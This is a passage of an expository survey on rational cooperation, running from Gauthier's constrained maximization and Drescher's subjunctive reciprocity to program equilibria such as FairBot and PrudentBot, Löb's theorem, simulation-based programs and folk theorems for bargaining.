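| Conditional cooperator | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 8/3 |

The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as the conditional cooperator against every program, and better against the one that always cooperates. This is awkward for Gauthier because, if a selfish agent should choose whichever disposition gives it the best results, and others can read dispositions accurately, the best choice among these four is one that exploits the program that always cooperates.

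Danielson gives a chapter to the question of whether the reciprocal cooperator is "a moral monster". One defence is that it protects cooperation in the long run by keeping down the number of programs that always cooperate. In a population of conditional cooperators, those programs earn 2/3, just as the conditional cooperators do, so without the reciprocal cooperator nothing prevents them from becoming common. Once they are common, a program that always defects can exploit them.

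This defence justifies some penalty for indiscriminate trust, but it doesn't justify profiting from that trust. Koons's recursively narrow complier penalises broad compliers by staying away from them, and gains nothing from them. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can withhold cooperation only by defecting, so he can't punish a trusting partner without also exploiting him.

Koons places the reciprocal cooperator at level 1 of his hierarchy, and he thinks this makes it unstable. The reciprocal cooperator refuses to deal with broad compliers but tolerates ordinary narrow compliers, who do deal with them. Ordinary narrow compliers therefore benefit from the policing without giving up deals with broad compliers. Agents have a reason to drop from level 1 to level 0, then to broad compliance, and finally to greed.

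The results also depend on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player protects herself by defecting against a defector. In Chicken, however, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so a player who knows that her opponent will defect does better to give way, as in the ultimatum game. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, simulated conditional and reciprocal cooperators in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, and treated the former as a model of contracts.

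### Reciprocity without an observer

Gauthier's agent treats others well because they can see what she is like. The computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a reason to treat others well that would apply even if they couldn't. In *Good and Real* (2006), he argued that a choice can be a means to an outcome without causing it, as in Newcomb's problem, where taking only box B is a means to finding it full. He held that a rational agent should leave the $1,000 behind even in the transparent version of the problem, where she can see the million.

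Drescher applied the same reasoning to ethics. Suppose a driver on an empty road sees a stranded motorist whom she will never meet again. Stopping would take her an hour. On another night, she may need help, and another driver will have to decide whether to stop. Her decision doesn't influence his, but if both decide from the same considerations, the reasoning that leads her to stop would lead him to stop too. Her choice to help therefore corresponds to being helped herself. Drescher saw this relation, called subjunctive reciprocity, as a rational basis for something like the Golden Rule.

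How much she gains from this depends on how closely the decisions are linked. Suppose being helped would save her ten hours, and she is as likely to be stranded as to pass someone who is. Stopping is then worthwhile if it raises the probability that others would stop for her by more than 0.1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where defecting is more tempting, a player should cooperate only if there is a probability above 3/4 that the other player's choice would match hers, whichever she makes.

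A CDT agent rejects the calculation, since her stopping makes no causal difference to what other drivers do. Even someone who accepts it may find the link between her choice and theirs weak, because most drivers stop or drive on out of habit, sympathy or fear, not because of an argument about subjunctive means. If she reasons as Drescher suggests, very few of the people she might one day need may reason the same way. On his view, the tendency of kind people to live among other kind people gives her no reason to stop, because, as in the smoking lesion case, the correlation doesn't run through her decision.

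On Gauthier's account, a person who could hide her character perfectly would have no reason to constrain the pursuit of her own interest. Drescher's proposal has the advantage of giving her one, because her decision would still be linked to those of people who think as she does, however well she hid her character.

### Whether the act is rational as well as the disposition

Even if constraint benefits an agent, the Foole can still say that cheating is rational once his partner has cooperated. Derek Parfit supported this kind of distinction with an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, so threats no longer affect him and the robber's best course is to leave. Taking the drug was rational, but that doesn't make what the man does under its influence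 rational.

Gauthier answers that practical reason applies primarily to dispositions. On his view, an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that was at least as useful to have as any other. He thinks a fully rational person can reflect on her standard of deliberation and change it if another would serve her better.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, thinks this reply undermines itself. If a person should have whichever disposition serves her best, she should become constrained before her partner decides whether to cooperate. But once he has cooperated, the constrained disposition no longer benefits her, so by the same rule she should exchange it for a straightforward one and defect. She can prevent this by making the change permanent, which explains why her partner can rely on her. But MacIntosh says that although it was rational for her to bind herself this way, she still acts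 irrationally when she keeps her word.

He then asks what a constrained disposition could be. It may be a mechanism, such as a habit or a compulsion, that makes her cooperate whatever she prefers at the time. In that case her cooperation is neither voluntary nor rational by Gauthier's own standard, which is that a rational choice satisfies the agent's present preferences. Or it may be a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. If she values this at 1/2, cooperating with a fellow cooperator is worth 2/3 + 1/2 to her, more than the 1 she would get by cheating. She now keeps her word willingly and rationally, but nothing constrains her, because she is doing what she most wants.

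MacIntosh prefers the second account. On that account, keeping the bargain is rational, but the person who keeps it is no longer the selfish person who adopted the disposition. The Foole has a reason to stop being selfish, if he can, but he still has a reason to cheat as long as he remains selfish.

Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes a way to avoid this choice. A resolute agent sticks to a plan even though she would now prefer to depart from it. MacIntosh's argument assumes that an agent who acts against her present preferences doesn't act voluntarily. Andreou instead treats preferences as comparative evaluations, which choices need not always follow, so an agent can knowingly take the option she ranks lower because her plan requires it. If this can be rational, paying to remove one's other options is often unnecessary.

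Defenders of resoluteness often distinguish between judging an action and judging the deliberative procedure that produced it. Andreou suspects that this contrast is too simple. She suggests that if we judge both as wholes, or both moment by moment, our verdicts on them won't conflict. Making an agreement and keeping it is better, as a whole, than never getting the agreement. If we judge moment by moment, cheating at the end looks better, but so does dropping the procedure that forbids it. This removes the contradiction in Gauthier's position, though the Foole can still ask why he should judge his actions and procedures as wholes.

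LDT gives a different answer, which depends on what the other person responds to. Parfit's robber leaves because of the drug, and he would stay away even if the drugged man did something sensible, provided the man remained immune to threats. Gauthier's partner, however, decides whether to cooperate by predicting whether the agent will keep his word. If he would break it, she will usually have foreseen this and refused to deal with him. On this view, keeping his word earns him the benefit, so no separate principle is needed to show that an act is rational because the disposition behind it is. The familiar objection remains that an agent who can see that his partner has already cooperated is certain to gain by cheating.

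Gauthier later moved away from the 1986 argument. According to Uzan-Milofsky's *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (2006), he stopped defending the book in detail from 1993 and decided that the Prisoner's Dilemma had been the wrong starting point. He turned to the assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate as long as the others will, so the difficulty is trusting them. He also replaced the language of maximizing utility with that of resolute deliberation. Uzan-Milofsky doubts that this helps. In her view, a person who deliberates in terms of mutual advantage has already accepted impartial limits on their own interest, so Gauthier is deriving morality from an idea of full rationality that already includes it.

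### Parties with nothing to withhold

Every version of the argument so far protects only people who have something to offer or refuse. Suppose a rancher could earn an extra $500 a year by diverting a stream, but this would ruin a farmer downstream who can't stop him or retaliate. Being able to read the rancher's character helps the farmer only if he has cooperation to withhold. If he can offer $600 worth of hay for the water, they have a gain of $100 to divide, and the rancher has a reason to care about his reputation for honest dealing. If he can offer only $200, the rancher does better to divert the stream, and on Gauthier's theory the farmer then has no claim to the water.

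People who judge character badly face a similar problem. They run a high risk of trusting a straightforward maximizer, so they are the most profitable people to deceive. Similarly, Danielson's reciprocal cooperator exploits unconditional cooperators because they cooperate whatever it does to them.

Gauthier accepted much of this. He held that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit, although others may care about them. His theory was only meant to cover the part of morality that binds people who don't care about each other, but the farmer needs protection most from such people, and the theory gives him none.

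Gauthier tries to limit the influence of power among people who cooperate by requiring them to bargain from a starting point free of coercion. Koons considers a practical argument for this requirement. If people could improve their terms by threatening each other, they would all spend resources on threats and defences. In his example, two people who do this each end up with 2, but each would get 3 if their agreement ignored any advantage won by force.

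Koons replies that people can avoid this waste and still reward strength by basing their agreement on what each would have seized in a lawless world with his natural abilities, ignoring any weapons he has actually acquired. Nobody then has a reason to arm himself, but the strong still get better terms than the weak. The wastefulness of threats is therefore a reason not to make them, but it doesn't show that the power to make them should have no effect on the division.

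Koons also shows how a majority can create an advantage of this kind without threatening anyone. Suppose two of three people can get 1 each by cooperating, while the third gets nothing alone. All three could cooperate under a scheme that gives them 2 each, or one that gives the first two 3 each and the third 1.5. If they bargain as individuals, Koons's version of Gauthier's rule selects the equal scheme. If the first two bind themselves into a bloc beforehand, the rule treats them as a unit with a stronger fallback position and selects the unequal scheme as fair. Each member of the bloc gains by joining it, so rational agents who follow the rule have a reason to form majorities against others.

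Subjunctive reciprocity may also give the rancher a reason to spare the stream that doesn't depend on what the farmer can offer. The rancher has power over the farmer, but a bank or a government may have power over the rancher. If they decide how to treat him by the same reasoning he uses with the farmer, then reasoning that leads him to spare the stream would also lead them to spare him. The argument weakens as the decisions become less alike.

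This argument also has less force for someone who knows that nobody is more powerful than she is. An updateless agent might still consider the weaker positions she could have occupied, but she would have to decide which to count and how likely each was. Counting the farmer's position would protect the farmer, but it is harder to say what would protect the rancher's cattle, since a cow never has to decide how to treat a rancher in its power.

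## Programs that read each other's code

Binmore doubted that people can commit to a disposition and let others see that they have done so. A computer program can do both, because its source code fixes how it will respond in every situation and another program can read that code before acting. Since the 1980s, game theorists have used such programs to study what selfish players could achieve if each knew the other's policy exactly.

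In a program game, the players of an ordinary game each submit a program to play it for them. Each program receives the other's source code and then chooses a move, and the players collect the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game. The players don't need LDT to benefit. A CDT player submits her program before the other program reads it, so her choice causes the other program's response.

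Most of the research concerns a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Without programs, selfish players both defect.

### Cooperating only with copies

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the idea to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Ariel Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz later presented it again, and Tennenholtz's 2004 paper made "program equilibrium" the usual name for the subject. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither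 has a reason to switch.

But a trivial difference destroys the cooperation. If two people write the same rule in different programming languages, or one of them renames a variable, their programs defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program CliqueBot and compare a population of its variants to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but she would have to judge them all herself in advance, and her program would defect against any program missing from the list, however cooperative it was.

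A more flexible program would respond to what the opponent does, not to how its code is written. The obvious method is to run the opponent's program and copy its move. But if both programs do this, they keep running each other in an endless loop and neither reaches a decision.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues' program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, instead of running the opponent. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proof must start from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. Arithmetic can express claims about a program's output because programs can be coded as numbers.

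FairBot cooperates only when it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because it finds no such proof, and it cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, because it finds one.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft. This result is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Mutual defection would also be consistent with both rules, and neither program's search for a proof seems to have anywhere to start. Slepnev's proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

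Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument has four steps.

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds a proof and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by the first step both are true.
3. Peano arithmetic can prove all of this, because it follows from the two programs' code. It can therefore prove "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true".
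4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "A and B". Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then P is true", which logicians know how to construct in arithmetic. Suppose S is provable. By checking the proof of S, the system can also prove that S is provable. Together, these two proofs give a proof of P. The theorem assumes that P is true if it is provable, so P is true. We have now shown that if S is provable, then P is true. This is S itself, so S has a proof, and P follows.

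The FairBots cooperate because they need a proof to cooperate but no proof to defect. The program CupodBot has the opposite rule, and cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. By the same argument, two copies of CupodBot find proofs of each other's defection and both defect, even though CupodBot looks more trusting than FairBot.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled what happens when FairBot and CupodBot meet, at least in the paper's proof system: FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code turns each program into the other. Since the proof system treats the two words symmetrically, the programs must make opposite moves. FairBot can't be the one that cooperates alone, so it must be the one that defects.

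FairBot avoids CliqueBot's main weakness. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and often even if they search for proofs from different axioms.

As defined so far, FairBot might search forever. In 2019, Andrew Critch therefore studied a version that considers only proofs up to some length *k*. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It implies that two copies cooperate once *k* is large enough, even though each might seem to need an endless chain of proofs about the other's proofs. Duclaux and colleagues confirm the result in their own system, but note that carrying out such searches is computationally impractical. They work out what the programs do by proving theorems about them, not by running them.

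### PrudentBot and unconditional cooperators

FairBot gets 3 from CooperateBot when it could get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw, and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no opponent can exploit it. It treats these opponents as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would, and is open to the same moral objection.

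The second test requires stronger axioms than the first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists. Proving this would amount to proving that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since inconsistent axioms prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. For the second test, PrudentBot therefore adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and it would not cooperate with itself without this axiom.

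This solution may not work when all searches have the same length limit. PrudentBot then needs a proof of at most *k* symbols that FairBot's search through all proofs of at most *k* symbols finds nothing. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. Duclaux and colleagues show that the limited PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself if such a proof exists, and defects against both otherwise. A programmer who wants to stop rewarding unconditional cooperators may therefore lose cooperation with everyone else.

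### Simulation instead of proof

It may be impossible to prove much about a complicated opponent, such as a large neural network. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that only has to run the opponent. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move.

The random element ends the recursion. When two copies meet, the first simulates the second, the simulated second simulates the first, and so on until a simulated copy happens to cooperate without running a simulation. The copy simulating it then cooperates, and so does each copy above it, up to the two real programs. If ε is 0.1, this takes nine simulations on average.

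The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, which gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε. If ε is 0.1, DefectBot averages 1.3, much less than the 3 available from mutual cooperation. Defecting yields more than cooperating only when ε exceeds 2/3.

These programs would be of limited use if each cooperated only with its own kind. Oesterheld's 2022 note compares four of the designs in the table below with one another, leaving out CliqueBot, which cooperates with none of them. One of the four is CIMCIC, a variant of FairBot devised by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell.

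| Program | When it cooperates | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | The opponent's code is identical to its own | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | It can prove that the opponent cooperates with it | Defects | Cooperates |
| CIMCIC | It can prove that if it cooperates, so does the opponent | Defects | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | It can prove that the opponent cooperates with it but not with DefectBot | Defects | Defects |
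| ε-grounded FairBot | Always with probability ε, and otherwise if the simulated opponent cooperates | Cooperates with probability ε | Cooperates |

All four programs cooperate with each other, and every pairing is an equilibrium. For example, FairBot would cooperate if it could prove that the simulating program cooperates, and the simulating program would then copy FairBot. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would therefore make it cooperate. Löb's theorem again guarantees that such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

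PrudentBot needs a small change to join the group, because the simulating program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε and would fail a test that demanded certain defection. The changed test must require only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ is no more than 1 − ε. The note mostly leaves out limits on proof length, so it does not resolve the doubt about PrudentBot when its proofs are limited. With the other three designs, people who choose very different methods can cooperate without agreeing on a method beforehand.

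### What simulation can sustain

Tennenholtz showed that programs that compare each other's source code can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what she could secure if the others tried to minimise her payoff. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) asked how many of these outcomes programs can sustain by simulating each other.

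With three players, Oesterheld's original program may never finish running. If each program simulates both of the others, each simulation may start two more, and simulations can multiply faster than random stopping ends them. If each program skips simulation with probability ε = 0.1, the process has at most a one in nine chance of finishing. A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but if it saw that opponent defect, it couldn't tell whether the opponent was defecting unprovoked or punishing the third player.

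Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program use its random numbers to decide which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in. A program in the first round moves immediately. A program in a later round simulates all the players in the earlier rounds, giving each simulated program a shortened list of random numbers, and then responds to what they did. Every simulation is in an earlier round than the program that started it, so the simulations eventually end. The simulating program also identifies who defected first.

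If all the programs share random numbers, they can sustain essentially everything that Tennenholtz's programs can. Without shared random numbers, they can't sustain as much, as an example about dividing treasure shows. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate takes 14 and leaves them with nothing. Two pirates can stop a defector by each hiring a lawyer, and each of the three then gets 9, but one lawyer alone can't stop anyone.

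Suppose the first pirate's program defects at random three quarters of the time. The other two programs can each detect this at most three quarters of the time, and without shared random numbers they don't necessarily detect it together. Sometimes only one hires a lawyer, and the first pirate keeps his 14. He averages 10.75 if the others respond with lawyers and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting, so either way he does better than by cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no programs that rely only on simulation can sustain 10 each in this setting. The pirates agree on what the equal division is, but their programs fail to sustain it because they can't coordinate the punishment.

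Simulation does answer Hobbes's Foole in a trust game. The first player receives $3, which she can keep or send to the second. Money she sends doubles to $6, and the second player can then return $4 or keep everything. The Foole would keep everything, so a first player who expected this would send nothing. But the second player can submit a program that always returns $4, and the first can submit one that simulates that program twice with independent random numbers and sends the money only if both simulations return $4.

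Two simulations are necessary because with only one, the second player could earn more by cheating occasionally. If her program kept everything with probability *q*, it would pass one simulation with probability 1 − *q* and earn her (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) dollars on average. This reaches $2.25 when *q* is one quarter, compared with $2 for always returning the money. With two simulations she averages (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*), which is never more than $2. She therefore has a purely selfish reason to submit an honest program, but only because the program can't be changed once the money has arrived.

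### Partial transparency

Others can rarely see exactly how a person, firm or neural network makes decisions. In 2023, Oesterheld and others studied a game in which each program receives only a number measuring how similar the two programs are. A player can submit a program that cooperates when the similarity is high and defects otherwise.

Franssen's calculation for constrained maximizers also applies to programs that sometimes misjudge similarity. With these payoffs, a player gains nothing by switching to DefectBot as long as each program judges correctly at least 60 per cent of the time. But the result assumes that no player can write a program that is judged similar and defects anyway.

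In a more general model by Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program on a fixed list. The belief depends on which program the other player submitted, but it need not identify that program. At one extreme, the belief assigns probability 1 to the submitted program. At the other, the belief is the same whatever the other player submits, and the game reduces to the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

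They then adapt programs such as FairBot to work with beliefs. The adapted program adds up the probabilities it assigns to opponents with which the original would cooperate, and cooperates if the total is at least α, which they call its caution. Unlike the original, the adapted FairBot can be exploited, because its beliefs may be wrong.

One of their theorems makes Binmore's objection precise. Suppose each player can replace her program with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move she likes. Then, if players don't choose among programs at random, the only outcomes of program equilibria are the equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection. Information about an opponent therefore helps only if changing one's behaviour also changes what the opponent sees. Testing a program on a known set of cases doesn't meet this condition,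 because its author can make it behave well on those cases and differently on others.

### How cooperation rises with transparency

To measure the effect of transparency, Duclaux and colleagues worked out how eight programs, including DefectBot, CooperateBot, CupodBot and a FairBot with limited search, play against each other. They checked these results with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. Their full table covers twelve programs and 78 pairings. They settled 69 of these, and the other nine depend on the open question about proof length that affects PrudentBot. The code is about 159,000 lines long, and language models wrote most of it. Since Lean checks every proof, a reader mainly has to check that ten basic definitions capture what the researchers meant.

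When the programs can read each other fully, the game has three groups of equilibria. In the first, both players always cooperate; in the second, they both cooperate with probability 11/18; and in the third, they always defect. In every equilibrium with full cooperation, both players choose FairBot at least a ninth of the time.

Duclaux and colleagues then used replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which a program becomes more common when it earns more than the population average. They started 1,000 populations with random mixtures of the eight programs, and all 1,000 ended in full cooperation. FairBot survived in every population, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which treats its opponent as the opponent would treat CooperateBot.

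FairBot does well even when it is rare, unlike Gauthier's constrained maximizer. It scores 1 against each DefectBot, the same as DefectBots score against each other, and 3 against another FairBot. Its small initial advantage grows as FairBots become more common.

The advantage can disappear if the population contains programs hostile to FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues added two programs, one of which cooperates with every program except FairBot, including DefectBot. The share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5 per cent, and most of the others were still at full defection when the simulation ended. With the original eight programs, the share is 95.9 per cent if the researchers assumed the wrong answer to the open question about proof length.

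Partial transparency was measured as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The tests covered behavioural signals, which make programs that act alike hard to tell apart, and code-based signals, which do the same for programs with similar source code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

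| Caution (α) | Behavioural signals | Code-based signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is sudden. With caution at 0.8 and behavioural signals, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it. Cooperation therefore doesn't require exact knowledge of the opponent, since a signal this informative still leaves about as much uncertainty as there would be among three equally likely programs. Below the threshold, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycle and both players cooperate about a fifth of the time.

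These figures describe eight programs the researchers selected, and starting mixtures that included all of them. The single threshold at each level of caution also depends on how they resolved the open question. Under the opposite answer, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at higher levels of caution cooperation also appears at some low levels of transparency, then disappears as transparency increases.

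### Language models that write the programs

An opponent's policy is difficult to read when it consists of millions of numbers in a neural network. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, avoid this by having each agent act through source code written by a language model. The model, OpenAI's o4-mini, reads the opponent's current program and writes one intended to do as well as possible against it, then revises it using error messages and the results of play. The two agents take turns, and the procedure keeps the pair of programs with the highest total payoff.

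Lin and colleagues tested the method on three small games in which both agents always receive the same payoff and have to coordinate on the best combination of moves. The agents quickly found it in all three, including a game where the best combination gives each agent 11 but both can lose 30 if only one makes the required move. The method was less reliable in a grid world where two agents had to collect food together. Some episodes came close to the best known result, but average performance was unstable and fell in the later stages.

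None of these tasks gives an agent a reason to defect or a payoff to divide, so the results don't show whether the method would produce cooperation between selfish agents. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the language model reads the opponent's code before play and treats it as fixed, while FairBot reads its opponent's code during play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to a fixed move is to defect, and an agent that has already fixed its own move gives the opponent no reason to cooperate.

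### Mutual defection remains an equilibrium

FairBot and the related programs give selfish players a reason to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player submits FairBot, the other can do no better than to submit it too, and each gets a payoff of 3. Neither player has to care about the other, expect to meet again or accept a new theory of rational choice.

But two players who both submit DefectBot are also in equilibrium. DefectBot ignores the other program's code, so a player who expects to face it gets at most 1 whatever she submits. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this result holds at every level of transparency and extends to any game that has an equilibrium without programs. If each player's fixed move is her best response to the other's, programs that simply make those moves are also in equilibrium.

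A player can't escape this by finding a program that is best against every opponent, because none exists. For any two programs, someone could write a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. FairBot does as well as any program against DefectBot, but against a program that cooperates with everyone except FairBot, it would get 3 less than another program could. Whether she should submit FairBot therefore depends on what she expects the other player to submit. The programs' access to each other's code doesn't settle this, because both players choose their programs before either program runs.

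## Why mutual prediction leaves the division open

Programs can sustain unequal outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as well as mutual defection and full cooperation. Suppose both players submit the same program, which defects against anything but a copy of itself. Against a copy, it defects half of the time as Player 1 and always cooperates as Player 2. If the payoffs are 3 each when both cooperate, 1 each when both defect, and 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when only one defects, Player 1 averages 3.5 and Player 2 averages 1.5. If either player submitted a different program, the other's program would defect and leave them with at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so this unequal division is as stable as an equal one.

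### What programs can enforce

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, worked out which outcomes programs can sustain in this way. In a game with finitely many players and moves, a set of payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It is feasible, which means that some combination of strategies produces these payoffs on average. Players may randomise, but each does so independently.
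- It is individually rational, which means that every player gets at least her threat point. This is the payoff the others can hold her to when they try to hurt her and she responds as well as she can. For player *i*, it is the minimum over the others' strategies of the maximum that *i* can get against them.

Every program must also reach a decision whatever code it reads, which Tennenholtz ensured by using a language without loops. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems because the original, about repeated games, was widely known among them before anyone published it.

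The demand game shows how the proof works. Let the players demand any whole number of dollars from $0 to $10. Each has a threat point of zero, since the other can demand all $10. Now let both submit a program with two instructions:

1. If the other program is identical to this one, demand $9 as Player 1 or $1 as Player 2.
2. Otherwise, demand $10.

The players receive $9 and $1. If Player 2 submits any other program, Player 1's program demands $10, so he gets nothing no matter what he asks for. If Player 1 submits any other program, she gets nothing for the same reason. Neither can gain by switching, so the 9 to 1 split is a program equilibrium.

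The same argument works with other amounts, such as $5 and $5 or $2 and $8. It even works with $2 and $2, which wastes $6. Fixed demands of $2 and $2 are not an equilibrium of the ordinary demand game, because either player could ask for $8 instead. Letting programs read each other therefore gives the players more outcomes to choose from.

Tennenholtz's general proof uses the same idea. The program lists each player's part in the chosen outcome and a punishment for each player who might submit a different program. With two players, no equilibrium gives either player less than her threat point, because she could always submit a program that ignores the other player's and plays whichever strategy guarantees her that much.

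Players who must randomise independently cannot reach some attractive outcomes. In an example from *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. The best equal payoff from independent choices is 3⅛ each, when each fights with probability 5/8. If they tossed a coin to decide who fights, each would average 5.

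For any finite two-person game, they construct a set of commitment devices with which the players can sustain every individually rational payoff pair, including pairs that require such a joint lottery. The devices are voluntary, meaning that a player can still make any move in the original game without committing herself, and no device can depend on which move she makes.

Each player names a lottery, picks a random number between 0 and 1, and chooses a fallback move. If both name the same lottery, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw the result. As long as one player picks her number at random, the other cannot rig the draw. If they name different lotteries, both play their fallback moves, which in this game means fighting.

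An even coin toss gives the players 5 each on average. A lottery that makes Player 1 the fighter four times out of five gives them 8 and 2 on average. The devices enforce either lottery equally well.

Other versions of the theorem also leave many outcomes open. Lance Fortnow (2009), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, proved one for players whose payoffs shrink as their programs take longer to run. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* shows in a single theorem that several ways of supporting cooperation, including contracts with side payments, can sustain any outcome that every player strictly prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. In the demand game, demands of $10 and $10 are a Nash equilibrium in which both players get nothing, so these methods can sustain every split that gives both players something.

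### Enforcement and selection

The players still have to choose a program. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld says that two people facing a Prisoner's Dilemma may simply be able to agree beforehand on which program to submit. In the demand game, the players bargain in that conversation. Player 1 suggests the program that gives her $9, and Player 2 suggests the one that gives him $9. If each submits their own favourite, the programs don't match, so both demand $10 and neither gets anything.

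Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a sale in a real estate office with a large stock of contracts, each of which takes effect only if both parties sign it. They expect the buyer and seller would probably settle on one by talking, but their theorem doesn't predict which. They also suggest it may be desirable to build devices that permit only fair outcomes, but the designer would already need to know which outcomes are fair.

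Vladimir Slepnev, who showed that two FairBots cooperate, concluded in an online discussion that fairness and enforcement are "orthogonal issues", meaning that solving one does not solve the other. He was replying to a contributor who had proposed a program for games with two moves per player. The program would make the safer move unless it could prove that the other move had a higher payoff.

Slepnev said the obvious way to extend this to larger games was to take any accepted method of finding a fair outcome, use proofs to reach it, and play safe if that failed. The accepted method would then choose the division, and the proofs would only enforce it, in place of comparing source code.

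Programs that can predict each other can still settle on an unequal division. Suppose two players are dividing $10. Player 1's program demands $9 if it can prove that the other program demands $1, and $10 otherwise. Player 2's program demands $1 if it can prove that the other demands $9, and $10 otherwise. Both programs find their proofs, by the same argument from Löb's theorem that shows that two FairBots cooperate. The players then divide the money 9 to 1, even if they wrote their programs in different languages, so making enforcement more robust also makes unequal divisions more robust.

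The contributor answered that the proposed program contained no idea of fairness and only maximised its own payoff. Slepnev thought this made success less likely, because a program that could maximise its payoff in every game against a copy of itself would also define a fair outcome for every game.

Players can only reach the fair divisions they can enforce, so the issues are not completely orthogonal. The rancher can earn $500 by diverting a stream, whatever the farmer does, so he gets at least that much in every program equilibrium, even if fairness requires him to leave the stream alone.

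Private information adds another limit. According to *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), when players know things that others don't, an enforceable outcome must also be incentive compatible, meaning that nobody can gain by acting as if she had different information. Suppose only the seller of the used car knows whether it is worth $5,000 or $6,000 to her, while everyone knows that the buyer values it at $8,000. An equal split of the gain requires a price of $6,500 in the first case and $7,000 in the second, so she will always claim $6,000.

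The players can keep these two prices only if they call off at least a quarter of the sales at $7,000. If they call off exactly a quarter, a seller who values the car at $5,000 gains $1,500 on average whether they lie or tell the truth. A single fixed price of $6,500 would avoid these lost sales, though some people may consider it less fair. Even with this limit, the players can enforce many different prices.

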